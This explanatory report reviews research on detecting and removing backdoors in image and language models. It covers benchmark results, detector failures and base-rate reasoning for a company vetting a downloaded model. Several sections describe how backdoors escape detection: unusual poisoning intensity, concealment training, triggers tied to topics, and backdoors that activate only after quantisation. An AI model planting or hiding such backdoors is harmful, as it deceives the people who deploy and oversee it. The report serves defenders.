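Metasift was the only defence that stopped the attacks on ImageNet-1K and left a usable model. On all four designs, accuracy was between roughly 66% and 80% and ASR was about 1% or less. But Metasift needs the training data, which a recipient rarely has, because it works by picking out a clean subset. It was also one of the worst defences on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was below 13% even without an attack, so its results there would not have predicted its success on ImageNet-1K. One possible reason for the poor results is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images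 per class, so a clean subset may be too small to train on.

On ImageNet-1K, the methods a recipient could use were either filters that let most attacks through or repairs that destroyed the model. NAD's ASR of 50% is particularly misleading because its accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a model would get by giving every picture the same one of 1,000 labels. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% if it isn't, so 50% probably means that half the repaired models gave every picture the attacker's label. NAD's ASR also averaged 50% in the runs with no backdoor.

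The runs without an attack also show how much accuracy a precautionary repair might remove. On clean CIFAR-100 models, average accuracy was about 68% after NAD and 40% after I-BAU, compared with 80% for undefended models. Xu and colleagues had measured a loss of only 5.7 percentage points when they ran I-BAU on a clean twin in BackdoorBench.

### Architecture, trigger and poisoning rate

Results for one network design were a poor guide to results for another. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can replace, cut the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. Many defences also removed much of the transformer's accuracy on MNIST, while the convolutional networks kept theirs. Developers had designed and tested most of these defences on convolutional networks, and Abad and colleagues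 suspect that some rely on features that transformers lack.

The type of trigger made little difference on MNIST but a large one on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB reduced the ASR to 1% or less for the simpler triggers while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus got past most defences. Metasift and AIBD (another repair method) reduced its ASR, but accuracy fell below 10%. NAD's overall ASR of about 25% on convolutional networks therefore averages near-complete successes and clear failures, and a recipient who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which to expect.

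An ASR after repair also means little without the ASR before it. Without a defence, WaNet worked on only 34% to 48% of triggered CIFAR-100 images, so a defence that left it at 45% may have done nothing. AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, so the ImageNet-1K results effectively test defences against only three attacks.

The poisoning rate affected some methods far more than others. As the poisoned share of CIFAR-100 rose from 0.5% to 20%, the ASR climbed from 8% to 68% under Metasift and from 67% to 99% under BadExpert. It hardly moved under I-BAU, from 24.6% to 26.2%, and fell from 32% to 25% under NAD. I-BAU and NAD, the two repairs for finished models, were thus among the methods least sensitive to the poisoning rate, which is mildly good news for recipients because they cannot know how much data the attacker poisoned.

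The researchers also tried three detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-100: Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, which looks for backdoors by adding noise to a network's neurons. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors across the different designs but missed successful Narcissus ones. UNICORN could not process MNIST's greyscale images without modification. The test used ten poisoned models, too few for precise detection rates, and did not measure false alarms.

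### Consistency and repeated runs

To measure how well a defence carries over, Abad and colleagues compared its ASR on different datasets with everything else held fixed. For each experiment, they took the mean ASR across the datasets and then the average distance from that mean:

(1/number of datasets) · Σ |ASR on dataset i − mean ASR|

They averaged this over all experiments and called the result the mean absolute difference score (MADS). If a defence leaves an ASR of 10% on MNIST, 30% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on ImageNet-1K, the mean is 40%, the distances from it are 30, 10 and 40 points, and the score is about 27. A score of 0 means the ASR is the same in every experiment.

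Most defences varied widely. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB came close to zero, and none of the three was usable on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU left models that were right about 2% of the time, Trap and Replace left them right about 14% of the time, and PDB produced no result. MADS leaves out accuracy, so a defence that wrecks every model can have a good score. A low score is worth having only in a defence that has already passed the other tests. (A defence that left every backdoor working perfectly would score 0.)

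Results also varied between repeated runs of the same setup. The researchers ran the defences ten times on ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-100, with BadNets and 0.5% poisoning. Accuracy was stable for most methods, but the ASR fluctuated greatly for more than half of them. Recipients can measure only accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether a repair had left the ASR high or low.

### Default settings

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. A learning rate that suits small photographs in ten classes may be far too high for ImageNet-1K, and NAD's collapse looks like that kind of problem. They kept the defaults because they considered this the only fair and realistic option.

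Their argument for realism is strong for ASR but weaker for accuracy. A recipient who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, so they can't compare settings to find the one that best stops the attack. Anyone with a few hundred labelled pictures, though, would notice that a repaired model was right 0.1% of the time and would try gentler settings, so a competent recipient could avoid the worst accuracy collapses in the table. But a repair gentle enough to preserve accuracy may also preserve the backdoor, and the recipient would see only the improvement in accuracy.

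All these experiments used images, so the company can't use them to predict how a particular repair would affect its language model. They do give it reason to doubt that a method will transfer.

### Detectors that need no data

Some detectors need neither clean samples nor assumptions about the attack. These "data-free" detectors would suit a recipient who has only a model's weights. Their developers report strong results but have rarely tested them on pretrained models, the kind people mostly download.

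*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), which the German research centre CISPA published in August, fills that gap with a benchmark that covers the common backdoor attacks and more than 30,000 models, over 1.5 times as many as TrojAI has in total. The existing methods failed on most of the pretrained models, a result the study describes as "leading to a false sense of security".

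The CISPA researchers improved the existing methods, but serious weaknesses remained. They then proposed a new signal, convergence speed, or how quickly a repeated calculation settles on an answer. It helped them find the cause of the remaining failures and build a data-free detector that outperformed the others. They still regard detection as an open problem, and the new detector will need independent testing.

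HTell, a data-free detector from May 2026, shows why such tests matter. It probes a classifier's prediction head, the last part of the network, which turns features into an answer, rather than reconstructing a trigger. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that HTell caught 99.03% of backdoored models and flagged 2.11% of clean ones on their own benchmark. Earlier data-free detectors had impressive figures too, although the CISPA study doesn't show that HTell fails.

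The company is less exposed to this problem than many recipients because it has old tickets and a possible reference model, so it doesn't have to rely on a data-free method.

### TrojAI detectors on other rounds

TrojAI's evaluators ran a similar check on their own contest, testing the detectors submitted to each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. The rounds were held between August 2020 and February 2021. Transfer should have been easy, since the models in all three rounds classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto road scenes.

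Few detectors did well on models from other rounds. The San Diego team's entries for the December 2020 round did well there but poorly on the rounds before and after. SRI's entries for the February 2021 round did well on its models but did not carry over to the earlier ones. The Purdue-led team improved. Its August 2020 detectors did poorly on the February 2021 models, but some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably on the December ones. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. It does suggest that developers can build broader detectors if they see more kinds of model, though it took this team three rounds of hidden tests.

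The evaluators also looked for overfitting, where a detector learns the peculiarities of its training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. Three early entries by the Purdue-led team in February 2021 did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next entry did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to beat the round's target, so a developer who compared the entries only on the training models would have chosen a worse detector.

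Scores on the test models were not significantly better than on the holdout models, which suggests that TrojAI's secrecy prevented repeated submissions from causing overfitting to the test models.

Moving methods to another type of data was harder still. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain.

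The October 2024 language-model round is the most relevant to the company because it used models trained to follow instructions, as the company's probably is. The detectors submitted to it had a ROC-AUC below 0.6, whereas BAIT and SRI's memorisation detector had reached 1.00 in the earlier language-model round. The submitted detectors' cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than assigning every model a 50% chance of a backdoor. These results show that a perfect score on a small set of language models can be a poor guide to performance on the next set, though one failed round doesn't prove that BAIT or Microsoft's scanner would fail on the company's model.

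### Which models are hard to judge?

If evaluators knew which kinds of model cause detectors to make mistakes, a recipient could at least tell whether its own model was one of them. TrojAI's evaluators tried to find out by training a decision tree to imitate each successful detector, using facts about the inspected model as inputs, such as its design, its accuracy and the number of passes through the training data. They then calculated how much each fact contributed to whether the detector was right or wrong.

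Across the rounds, the choice among well-known designs usually mattered little, while training details such as the learning rate and batch size mattered more. Detectors did worse on models with few classes. In the image round of September 2022, they were right about 76% of the time on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more. Averages over all teams could also hide large differences between designs. In that round, detectors from Peraton and Indiana University were right about 95% of the time on ResNet-50 models but only 67% on MobileNet models, a design for phones and other small devices.

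Some patterns reversed between rounds. In February 2021, less accurate backdoored models were harder to detect, while in September 2022 more accurate ones were. The evaluators suggest that changes in the detectors, datasets and models may explain this. They also had only about 300 models in the February 2021 round, although the model properties they considered could combine in about 900 million ways. Readers can use the results to see what can affect detection, but not to decide which models are safe.

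### How much do a detector's settings matter?

A recipient who wants to use a TrojAI detector on a new kind of model will usually have to retrain it and choose its settings. The evaluators tested how much the choice of settings affects two of the best detectors. One, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), used gradient boosting on decision trees and had a ROC-AUC of 0.987. The evaluators varied one setting at a time within the range ICSI recommended, retrained the detector 128 times for each setting, and ran every version on 119 models. They counted a probability above 50% as an alarm.

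| Setting varied | Wrong about clean models | Wrong about backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of features considered | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Learning rate | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| Number of trees | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Minimum examples needed to split a branch | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Minimum examples at the end of a branch | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The last two settings hardly mattered. But although the detector's published results were nearly perfect, a user who chose the number of features at random from the recommended range would, on average, have wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the clean models.

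The other detector, from the Purdue-led team, had a ROC-AUC of 0.992. Two of its settings apparently made no difference to its results. Varying either one gave exactly 1,024 wrong answers in total, the number expected if the detector misjudged the same eight models in all 128 versions. It was sensitive to its learning rate, as ICSI's detector was.

A detector isn't necessarily sensitive to its settings, but its ROC-AUC at the developers' chosen settings doesn't show whether it is. The evaluators could see which settings caused errors because they knew which of the 119 models had backdoors. To do the same, the company would need models like the ones it uses, labelled as clean or backdoored.

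### Combining detectors

If single detectors are unreliable on new models, using several may help. The TrojAI report explains why with Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting. Suppose three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The benefit depends on the detectors failing on different models, which is more likely if different teams built them in different ways.

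In one TrojAI analysis, researchers trained a program to combine the scores from each team's best detector. In 10 of the 11 rounds they analysed, the combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector. In one of the rounds on judging reviews, it cut cross-entropy from 0.252 to 0.134.

Another analysis shows that the gain may not carry over to holdout models. In each of nine rounds, the evaluators combined between 5 and 20 good submissions, including multiple versions by the same team. They tried both a weighted sum, which could give unhelpful detectors a weight of zero, and a support vector machine, a more flexible method. One of the combinations came first in all nine rounds on the test models, but in only five on the holdout models.

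The holdout results are a better guide than the test results, because the evaluators had used the test results to decide which detectors to include. Some combinations of detectors did badly on the holdout models. In the question-answering round, the best single detector had a cross-entropy of 0.399 on these models, while the combinations scored 0.483 and 0.701. A score of 0.701 is slightly worse than giving every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor.

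This is a reason for the company to use methods that look for different things, such as BAIT, Microsoft's scanner and a comparison with the original weights. It can't copy TrojAI's way of combining scores, because learning how much each score should count takes many models already known to be clean or backdoored.

### The gap in model size

The TrojAI language models had up to 9 billion parameters, and Microsoft tested its scanner on models of up to 14 billion. In 2026, developers released open-weight models with about a trillion parameters. Each is about 70 times the size of the largest model Microsoft tested and takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the company's download. At least one of the three closed OpenAI models in BAIT's tests may have more than 14 billion parameters, but OpenAI has not published their sizes.

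This gap matters most for weight analysis, since its accuracy in TrojAI fell as models grew. The effect on other methods is harder to predict. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, which might help a scanner that looks for leaked triggers, but might also make the trigger harder to find among many other memorised phrases. Models of this size also usually use only a small share of their weights for each token, so a scan that uses a few hundred prompts may hardly activate some parts of the network.

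The size of the company's 8-billion-parameter model is not in itself a reason to distrust the published results. No comparable evidence exists for trillion-parameter models. A recipient of one would have to test a scanner on deliberately backdoored copies of it, but few organisations can afford to fine-tune a model that large even once.

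## Do detectors catch backdoors planted in other ways?

Researchers who build a benchmark want backdoors that work reliably, because it is hard to test a defence against one that doesn't. TrojAI's first language-model round, for example, included a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. But Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that an attacker may be content once a backdoor works often enough, and will then care more about escaping detection.

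Each kind of detector relies on some effect that a strong, reliable backdoor usually has, but a backdoor can work without some of these effects. A weight-analysis classifier is trained on examples of backdoored weights, so it may miss a backdoor if the attacker's training changed the weights much less, or much more, than in those examples. Trigger inversion works only if its search finds the trigger and the trigger's effect is strong enough to stand out. BAIT needs the planted response to keep a high probability from one token to the next. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples and reacting to fragments of the trigger.

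*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, shows that a trigger doesn't always stand out from other tokens. In one test, the researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the attacker's behaviour appeared. They included the real trigger in the list, an advantage that no recipient has. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. In the rest, other tokens had at least as much effect, and in one 4-billion-parameter model the real trigger ranked 345th. Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, texts that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

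One backdoor in the benchmark has no trigger phrase and instead makes the model turn negative whenever the conversation concerns a particular public figure. Hughes and colleagues think a search over tokens cannot find it. But triggers based on meaning can make a backdoor easier to find. A backdoor that the researchers trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time, so a defender would have had more ways to find it by chance.

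### How hard the attacker trains

Yan and colleagues tested whether detection depends on how intensely a model learns from poisoned data. They kept the trigger types the same and changed only ordinary training settings. "Conservative" training stopped as soon as the backdoor worked acceptably, while "aggressive" training continued well past that point. They compared both with the moderate settings typical of benchmarks.

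Most of the models were versions of RoBERTa-Base, an older and fairly small language model, fine-tuned either to judge whether film reviews were positive or to identify hate speech in forum posts. Each trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The researchers ran two trigger-inversion detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, and a weight-analysis classifier that had won an earlier detection contest. The classifier used five weight statistics from each layer and was trained on 100 models made with typical settings.

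All three detectors did reasonably well on a standard test of 140 TrojAI review classifiers, half of them backdoored. They caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and passed 83% to 100% of the clean ones. The next table shows the share of the researchers' own backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers.

| Detector | Task | Moderate training | Conservative training | Aggressive training |
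|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Hate speech | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| PICCOLO | Hate speech | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Weight statistics | Hate speech | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| DBS | Film reviews | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| PICCOLO | Film reviews | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Weight statistics | Film reviews | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the experiment's 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95%, so a recipient would have seen nothing unusual in the models' performance on ordinary inputs. The backdoors remained effective, with an average ASR of at least 74% for every combination of task, trigger and training intensity.

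The two trigger-inversion detectors could fail for different reasons, depending on how aggressively the model was trained. In a conservatively trained model, the search could still move towards the right trigger, but the classifier's error at that trigger was about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 after moderate training. A detector that looks for a very low error would probably miss it. In an aggressively trained model, the exact trigger worked extremely well but slightly different triggers had hardly any effect, so the search had no slope to follow.

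The weight-analysis classifier passed every aggressively trained model on the hate-speech task as clean, even though aggressive training moved the weights further from those of a clean model than the other settings did. The larger shift should have made the backdoor more conspicuous, but the classifier had learned to recognise only moderately trained backdoors. The same thing happened with two other network designs. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier's detection rate fell from 77% to 17% with conservative training and 7% with aggressive training. The company can compare its model directly with the original, so it would notice an unusually large difference.

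Two detection rates in the table went up, but PICCOLO's rise from 2% to 31% came entirely from models with a rare-word trigger. DBS caught at least 90% of the rare-word backdoors on the hate-speech task at every training intensity. A single odd word is easy to reconstruct, whereas triggers based on sentences or sentence structures use common words that also appear in clean text. The type of trigger also affected the results in Abad and colleagues' image tests.

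Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained in more varied ways to detectors' training examples, and also using these models to set thresholds. That would probably help with these failures. The percentages cover only backdoored models, though, so they don't show how many false alarms a more sensitive threshold would cause.

An attacker doesn't need to have studied detectors to cause any of these failures. Some attackers will use training settings outside the benchmark's usual range for unrelated reasons, such as haste or a small budget.

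### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's evaluators left many of the models they trained out of the benchmark because the backdoors weren't reliable enough. They later used some of these models to test whether detectors built for strong backdoors could also catch weak ones.

In the question-answering round, a backdoored model qualified only if its triggered answers scored above 0.75 on a measure of how closely they matched the attacker's answers. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. Reese and colleagues ran every detector teams had submitted by March 2024 on these rejected models, whose backdoors were weak. ROC-AUC usually fell slightly, with a median fall of less than 0.05.

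The evaluators found no strong relationship between a detector's original score and how much that score fell, so the median over all submissions doesn't seem to hide a large drop among the good detectors. It could have done so, because detectors that were already guessing had little room to fall.

Results differed in the language-model round, where the evaluators ran each team's best detector on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. Four of these detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the original test. On the 12 models, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance.

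Detection held up better in question answering, which is surprising because most of the backdoors there were far weaker. A language model counted as having a low ASR even if its trigger worked 94% of the time. The difference may be due to what the detectors measured. Weight statistics were among the successful methods in question answering, and training that only partly succeeds in planting a backdoor may still change the weights in a recognisable way. The detectors with perfect scores in the language-model round included BAIT and SRI's memorisation detector, which look for traces of the planted text and would find fewer of them in a model that had learned the text less firmly. This is a guess, but recipients could test it by running both kinds of detector on the same weak backdoors.

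The 12 models may also have differed from the originals in more than their ASR. Such a difference can be misleading, as TrojAI's experiments with linear probes show. Across all the backdoors in those experiments, those with a higher ASR were much easier to detect (correlation 0.82), but most of this correlation came from one detail of how the evaluators had arranged the poisoned training texts. The probes' ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 with one arrangement and 0.865 with the other. Among backdoors with the same arrangement, the correlation with ASR was only 0.48 in the first group and −0.20 in the second.

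Twelve models is also a very small sample. If the evaluators compared them with, say, six clean ones, a single clean model that outscored all 12 would lower a detector's ROC-AUC by 0.17. The original perfect scores came from an equally small test, and the evaluators picked each team's entry for its high score, so some decline was likely on any new set of models. But chance alone would rarely reduce a nearly perfect detector to guessing. The test is good evidence that a score of 1.0 can fail to carry over to slightly weaker backdoors. It can't show which of the four detectors is best, or how often they would fail in general.

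### Attackers who know the detector

None of these tests used an adaptive attacker, who designs a backdoor to defeat a particular detector. To test a defence against one, researchers assume the attacker knows fully how the defence works and try to plant a backdoor that gets past it. They then report how often the defence still succeeds and how large the drawbacks are for the attacker, such as extra computing time or a lower ASR.

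A published defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works, because they can read the paper and run the code too. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the backdoored models in a benchmark, and the other 10% escape by luck. An attacker with a copy of the detector can check whether a backdoored model escapes it before releasing the model. The 90% therefore applies only to attackers who don't check, and the rate for those who do could be far lower. Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows everything about a system except its secret key, and a public detector usually has no secret key.

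It is not entirely clear how often researchers run such tests. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that defences are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers", yet more than half of the papers they reviewed considered an adaptive attacker. Perhaps many of those papers discuss adaptive attackers without testing against them.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) presents a method for making existing image detectors more sensitive, tests it against an attack designed to defeat it, and reports "promising detection results". That is better than no test, but the same people built the defence and the attack. Although they know the method's weak points best, they have the least reason to exploit them, so a result from an independent group would carry more weight.

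Most backdoors in the literature are much cruder than this. The LessWrong forum post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that research backdoors rely on cheap fine-tuning, and that a model attacked so naively would be unlikely to reach production. Reese and colleagues also acknowledge that TrojAI explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent. One benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some of the techniques it tested could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably uncover the backdoors themselves.

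Defenders sometimes argue that a detector doesn't have to be unbeatable if it makes attacks harder. Hughes and colleagues provide some evidence of how much harder. They trained models with a technique meant to hide backdoors from detectors that examine a model's internal workings. The technique roughly doubled the computing resources the attacker needed and often stopped the backdoor from working. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without the technique. Backdoors that changed the tone of the model's answers still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, neither kind of backdoor survived, and the model lost much of its ordinary ability.

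This experiment measured whether the hidden backdoors still worked, but not how well they escaped detection. Doubling the compute required would deter few attackers, since planting a backdoor takes so little. Failed attempts are probably a greater burden, because the attacker has to notice them, understand them and try again. Using several detectors that check for different things should add to that burden, because one backdoor would have to get past all of them.

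Another possible reply is to keep the detector private, so that attackers can't test their backdoors against it. But then recipients can't check its error rates. Secrecy also works badly for a hub that scans every upload and displays the result, because an attacker can test a backdoor by uploading it. The company can keep its detector secret more easily, because it scans the model once, on its own machines, and the uploader never learns which detector it used or what it found. But if the company picks a well-known public detector, the attacker may have guessed the choice and tested against it beforehand.

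Neither reply makes a detector safe against every attacker, and theorists have proved that, under some assumptions, certain backdoors are undetectable. Yan and colleagues suggest that recipients who can monitor a model in use should consider catching the backdoor when it activates, instead of relying only on a scan beforehand.

### Models that change after the scan

Suppose the company's model passes every scan. Before putting it into service, an engineer compresses it so that it will run on cheaper hardware. The usual method is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. In a simple 8-bit version, the program finds the largest weight in a block, ignoring its sign, and computes a step size

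s = largest weight / 127

The program then replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of the step s. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and a weight of 0.0123 becomes 0.010. With 4 bits, the program divides by 7 instead of 127, so the step is about 0.091 and the same weight becomes 0. Eight-bit quantisation would shrink the company's 16-gigabyte model to about 8 gigabytes.

The compressed model differs slightly from the one the company scanned. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested how this affects defences. They planted a backdoor triggered by a small white square in two ResNet-18 image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs. They then tried five defences on each classifier at three levels of precision, for ten attempts at each level.

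| Precision | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Traffic-sign accuracy | Traffic-sign ASR | Detections in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (full) | 90.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.4% | 2 |
| 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.4% | 0 |
| 4-bit (simulated) | 52.7% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 1 |

At 8 bits, all five defences failed and the backdoors worked as well as before. However, four of the five had already failed on both models at full precision, so the only detections lost were two by Neural Cleanse. Pandey and Ye partly attribute the other failures to their use of standard settings. Another likely reason is that two of the defences look for poisoned examples in the training data, but the test gave them clean data.

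At full precision on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found a mask of size 215.6 for the attacker's class, against a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit model, the mask for every class had a size of exactly 27.9, so no class stood out. Pandey and Ye explain that rounding the weights creates flat stretches and sudden jumps, which leave the search without useful gradients.

The cause may be simpler than that. The PyTorch function they used normally compresses only a network's linear layers, and a ResNet-18 has just one. Most of the "8-bit" model was therefore probably still at full precision, which would explain why accuracy and ASR did not change even in the first decimal place. The compressed layer may have passed no gradients back at all, in which case the search would have responded only to the penalty on mask size and reached the same result for every class. The 4-bit test fits this explanation. The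 rounding there was much coarser, but the software still did its calculations at full precision, and Neural Cleanse caught the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. (It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, which the rounding had badly damaged.)

If so, the failure has more to do with software than with any change in the backdoor, and a defender might avoid it by converting the compressed weights back to ordinary numbers before scanning. The experiment shows that compressing a model can cause a detector to give a clean result even when the backdoor works more than 99% of the time. It covers only one network design and one simple attack, so it can't establish how often this happens.

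Pandey and Ye recommend scanning at full precision, before compression. This also makes it easier for the company to compare the model with the original, since rounding adds a small error to every weight and could hide the differences left by fine-tuning. But a full-precision scan isn't enough by itself. Pandey and Ye cite earlier research on backdoors that become active only after compression. Testing the full-precision model for the attacker's behaviour would not reveal these backdoors.

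Behaviour can also differ between hardware platforms, so Pandey and Ye advise testing on the target hardware as well as at the final precision. A new adapter, a different chat template or the company's monthly fine-tuning on new tickets can change how the model responds too, so it makes sense to test again after any of these changes.

The company should scan the full-precision download first, then compress it, load it on the servers it will use, and repeat whatever tests still work on the version that will run. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner are good candidates for the second round because they don't need gradients, although their results at full precision don't guarantee that they will work as well at 8 bits. The company should also retry any suspicious phrases from the first scan. Anyone who downloads an already compressed model can't do the full-precision scan, and should ask the uploader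 for the original weights.

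## What does an alarm or a clean scan tell the recipient?

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and it flags the company's model. To estimate the chance that this model has a backdoor, the company also needs the base rate, the share of backdoored models among those it might have downloaded. The detector's two rates alone don't establish a 90% or 95% chance, because they describe how it performs on models whose status is already known.

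### Bayes' rule

Let p be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives

chance of a backdoor after an alarm = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

chance of a backdoor after a clean scan = p(1 − D) / [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

In a benchmark with 1,000 backdoored and 1,000 clean models, the detector flags 900 of the backdoored models and 50 of the clean ones. So 900 of its 950 alarms, or about 95%, are correct.

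If one in a thousand models on a hub has a backdoor, then in a sample of 100,000 the detector flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%. Of the 94,915 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, so a clean scan lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

| Base rate | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
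|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1 in 87 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 95,000 |

At any base rate, an alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 18 (90% divided by 5%), and a clean scan divides them by 9.5. The rows differ because the number of clean models that can set off a false alarm changes with the base rate.

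Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that Stefan Axelsson warned of it in 2000, in work on network intrusion detection. Most of the machine-learning intrusion detectors the paper reviewed still flagged around one harmless event in a hundred.

If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets this rate would require testing it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, but TrojAI's largest test set had only about 250.

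A hub with 3.27 million models would get more than 160,000 false alarms from the detector with a 5% false-positive rate. The company has only one alarm to follow up, and a 1.8% chance that customers can get refunds with a secret phrase is probably worth some of an engineer's time.

### How common are backdoors?

Nobody knows what share of public models have a backdoor in their weights. No case has been confirmed outside research, but the searches that found none would have missed many kinds of backdoor.

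*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports scanning 77,974 PyTorch and Keras model files from Hugging Face for malicious code. The scanner flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed all of them, a rate of about 1 in 3,400. The true rate may be higher, since nobody inspected the files that passed. If backdoors in weights were equally common, which is purely an assumption, an alarm would mean a 0.5% chance of a backdoor, and a clean scan would mean a chance of about 1 in 32,000.

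*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) points out that people install malware far less often than experiments on malware detection assume, and advises researchers to discuss false positives in relation to the base rate. For the detector above, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is 95% in a balanced benchmark, a figure a vendor could honestly quote, but only 1.8% on the imagined hub.

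The base rate also depends on where a model comes from. A file from the original developer's account is presumably safer than a copy a stranger uploaded under a similar name. The company can't know the exact base rate for its uploader, but it can try a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate. At a base rate of 1 in 100, a model that triggers an alarm has about a 15% chance of being backdoored, and at 1 in 10,000 the chance is about 0.2%. If the company would investigate in either case, it doesn't need a better estimate.

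### Backdoors the detector cannot see

The 90% detection rate in these calculations holds only for backdoors like the ones in the test. Yan and colleagues saw one detector's rate fall from 100% to zero when they trained the same backdoors more intensively.

Suppose again that one model in a thousand has a backdoor, but that only half the backdoors are the kind the detector was built to find. It catches 90% of those. The other half leave no trace it measures, so it flags them as often as it flags clean models, 5% of the time. Among 100,000 models, 5 with the first kind of backdoor pass the scan, as do 47.5 with the second. A clean scan therefore lowers the risk only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800, and nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from backdoors the detector wasn't built to find.

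The risk of that kind of backdoor is 1 in 2,000 both before and after the scan. Running the scan again, or using another detector with the same blind spot, would not change this. If the company is mainly worried about a backdoor that reacts to a topic, a clean result from a scanner built for fixed phrases should barely reduce that worry.

### What can a small test support?

Bayes' rule needs a detection rate and a false positive rate, and both usually come from small tests. Suppose a detector catches all six backdoored models in a test. Its true detection rate could be 100%, but a detector that catches only 61% would also get six out of six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The usual way to express this is a 95% lower bound, the lowest rate that the result does not make implausible. When a detector misses none of n models, the bound is

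lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Result | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 61% |
| 12 of 12 | 78% |
| 60 of 60 | 95% |
| 59 of 60 | 92% |
| 300 of 300 | 99% |

The TrojAI language-model round with perfect scores had 12 test models. If half of them had backdoors, a perfect score supports a detection rate of at least 61%.

Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors, so its true detection rate could be as low as about 76%. It caught 10 of the 12 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the nearest match to the company's download, and the detection rate for those could be as low as about 56%. The false positive rate, which Microsoft describes as low, could be as high as 21% because the test included only 13 clean models.

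The strength of an alarm as evidence depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate is zero, Bayes' rule makes every alarm certain proof of a backdoor, even if only one model in a million has one. With the pessimistic values of 76% for the detection rate and 21% for the false positive rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by less than four, so a risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 270. Thirteen clean models are too few to show which case is closer to the truth.

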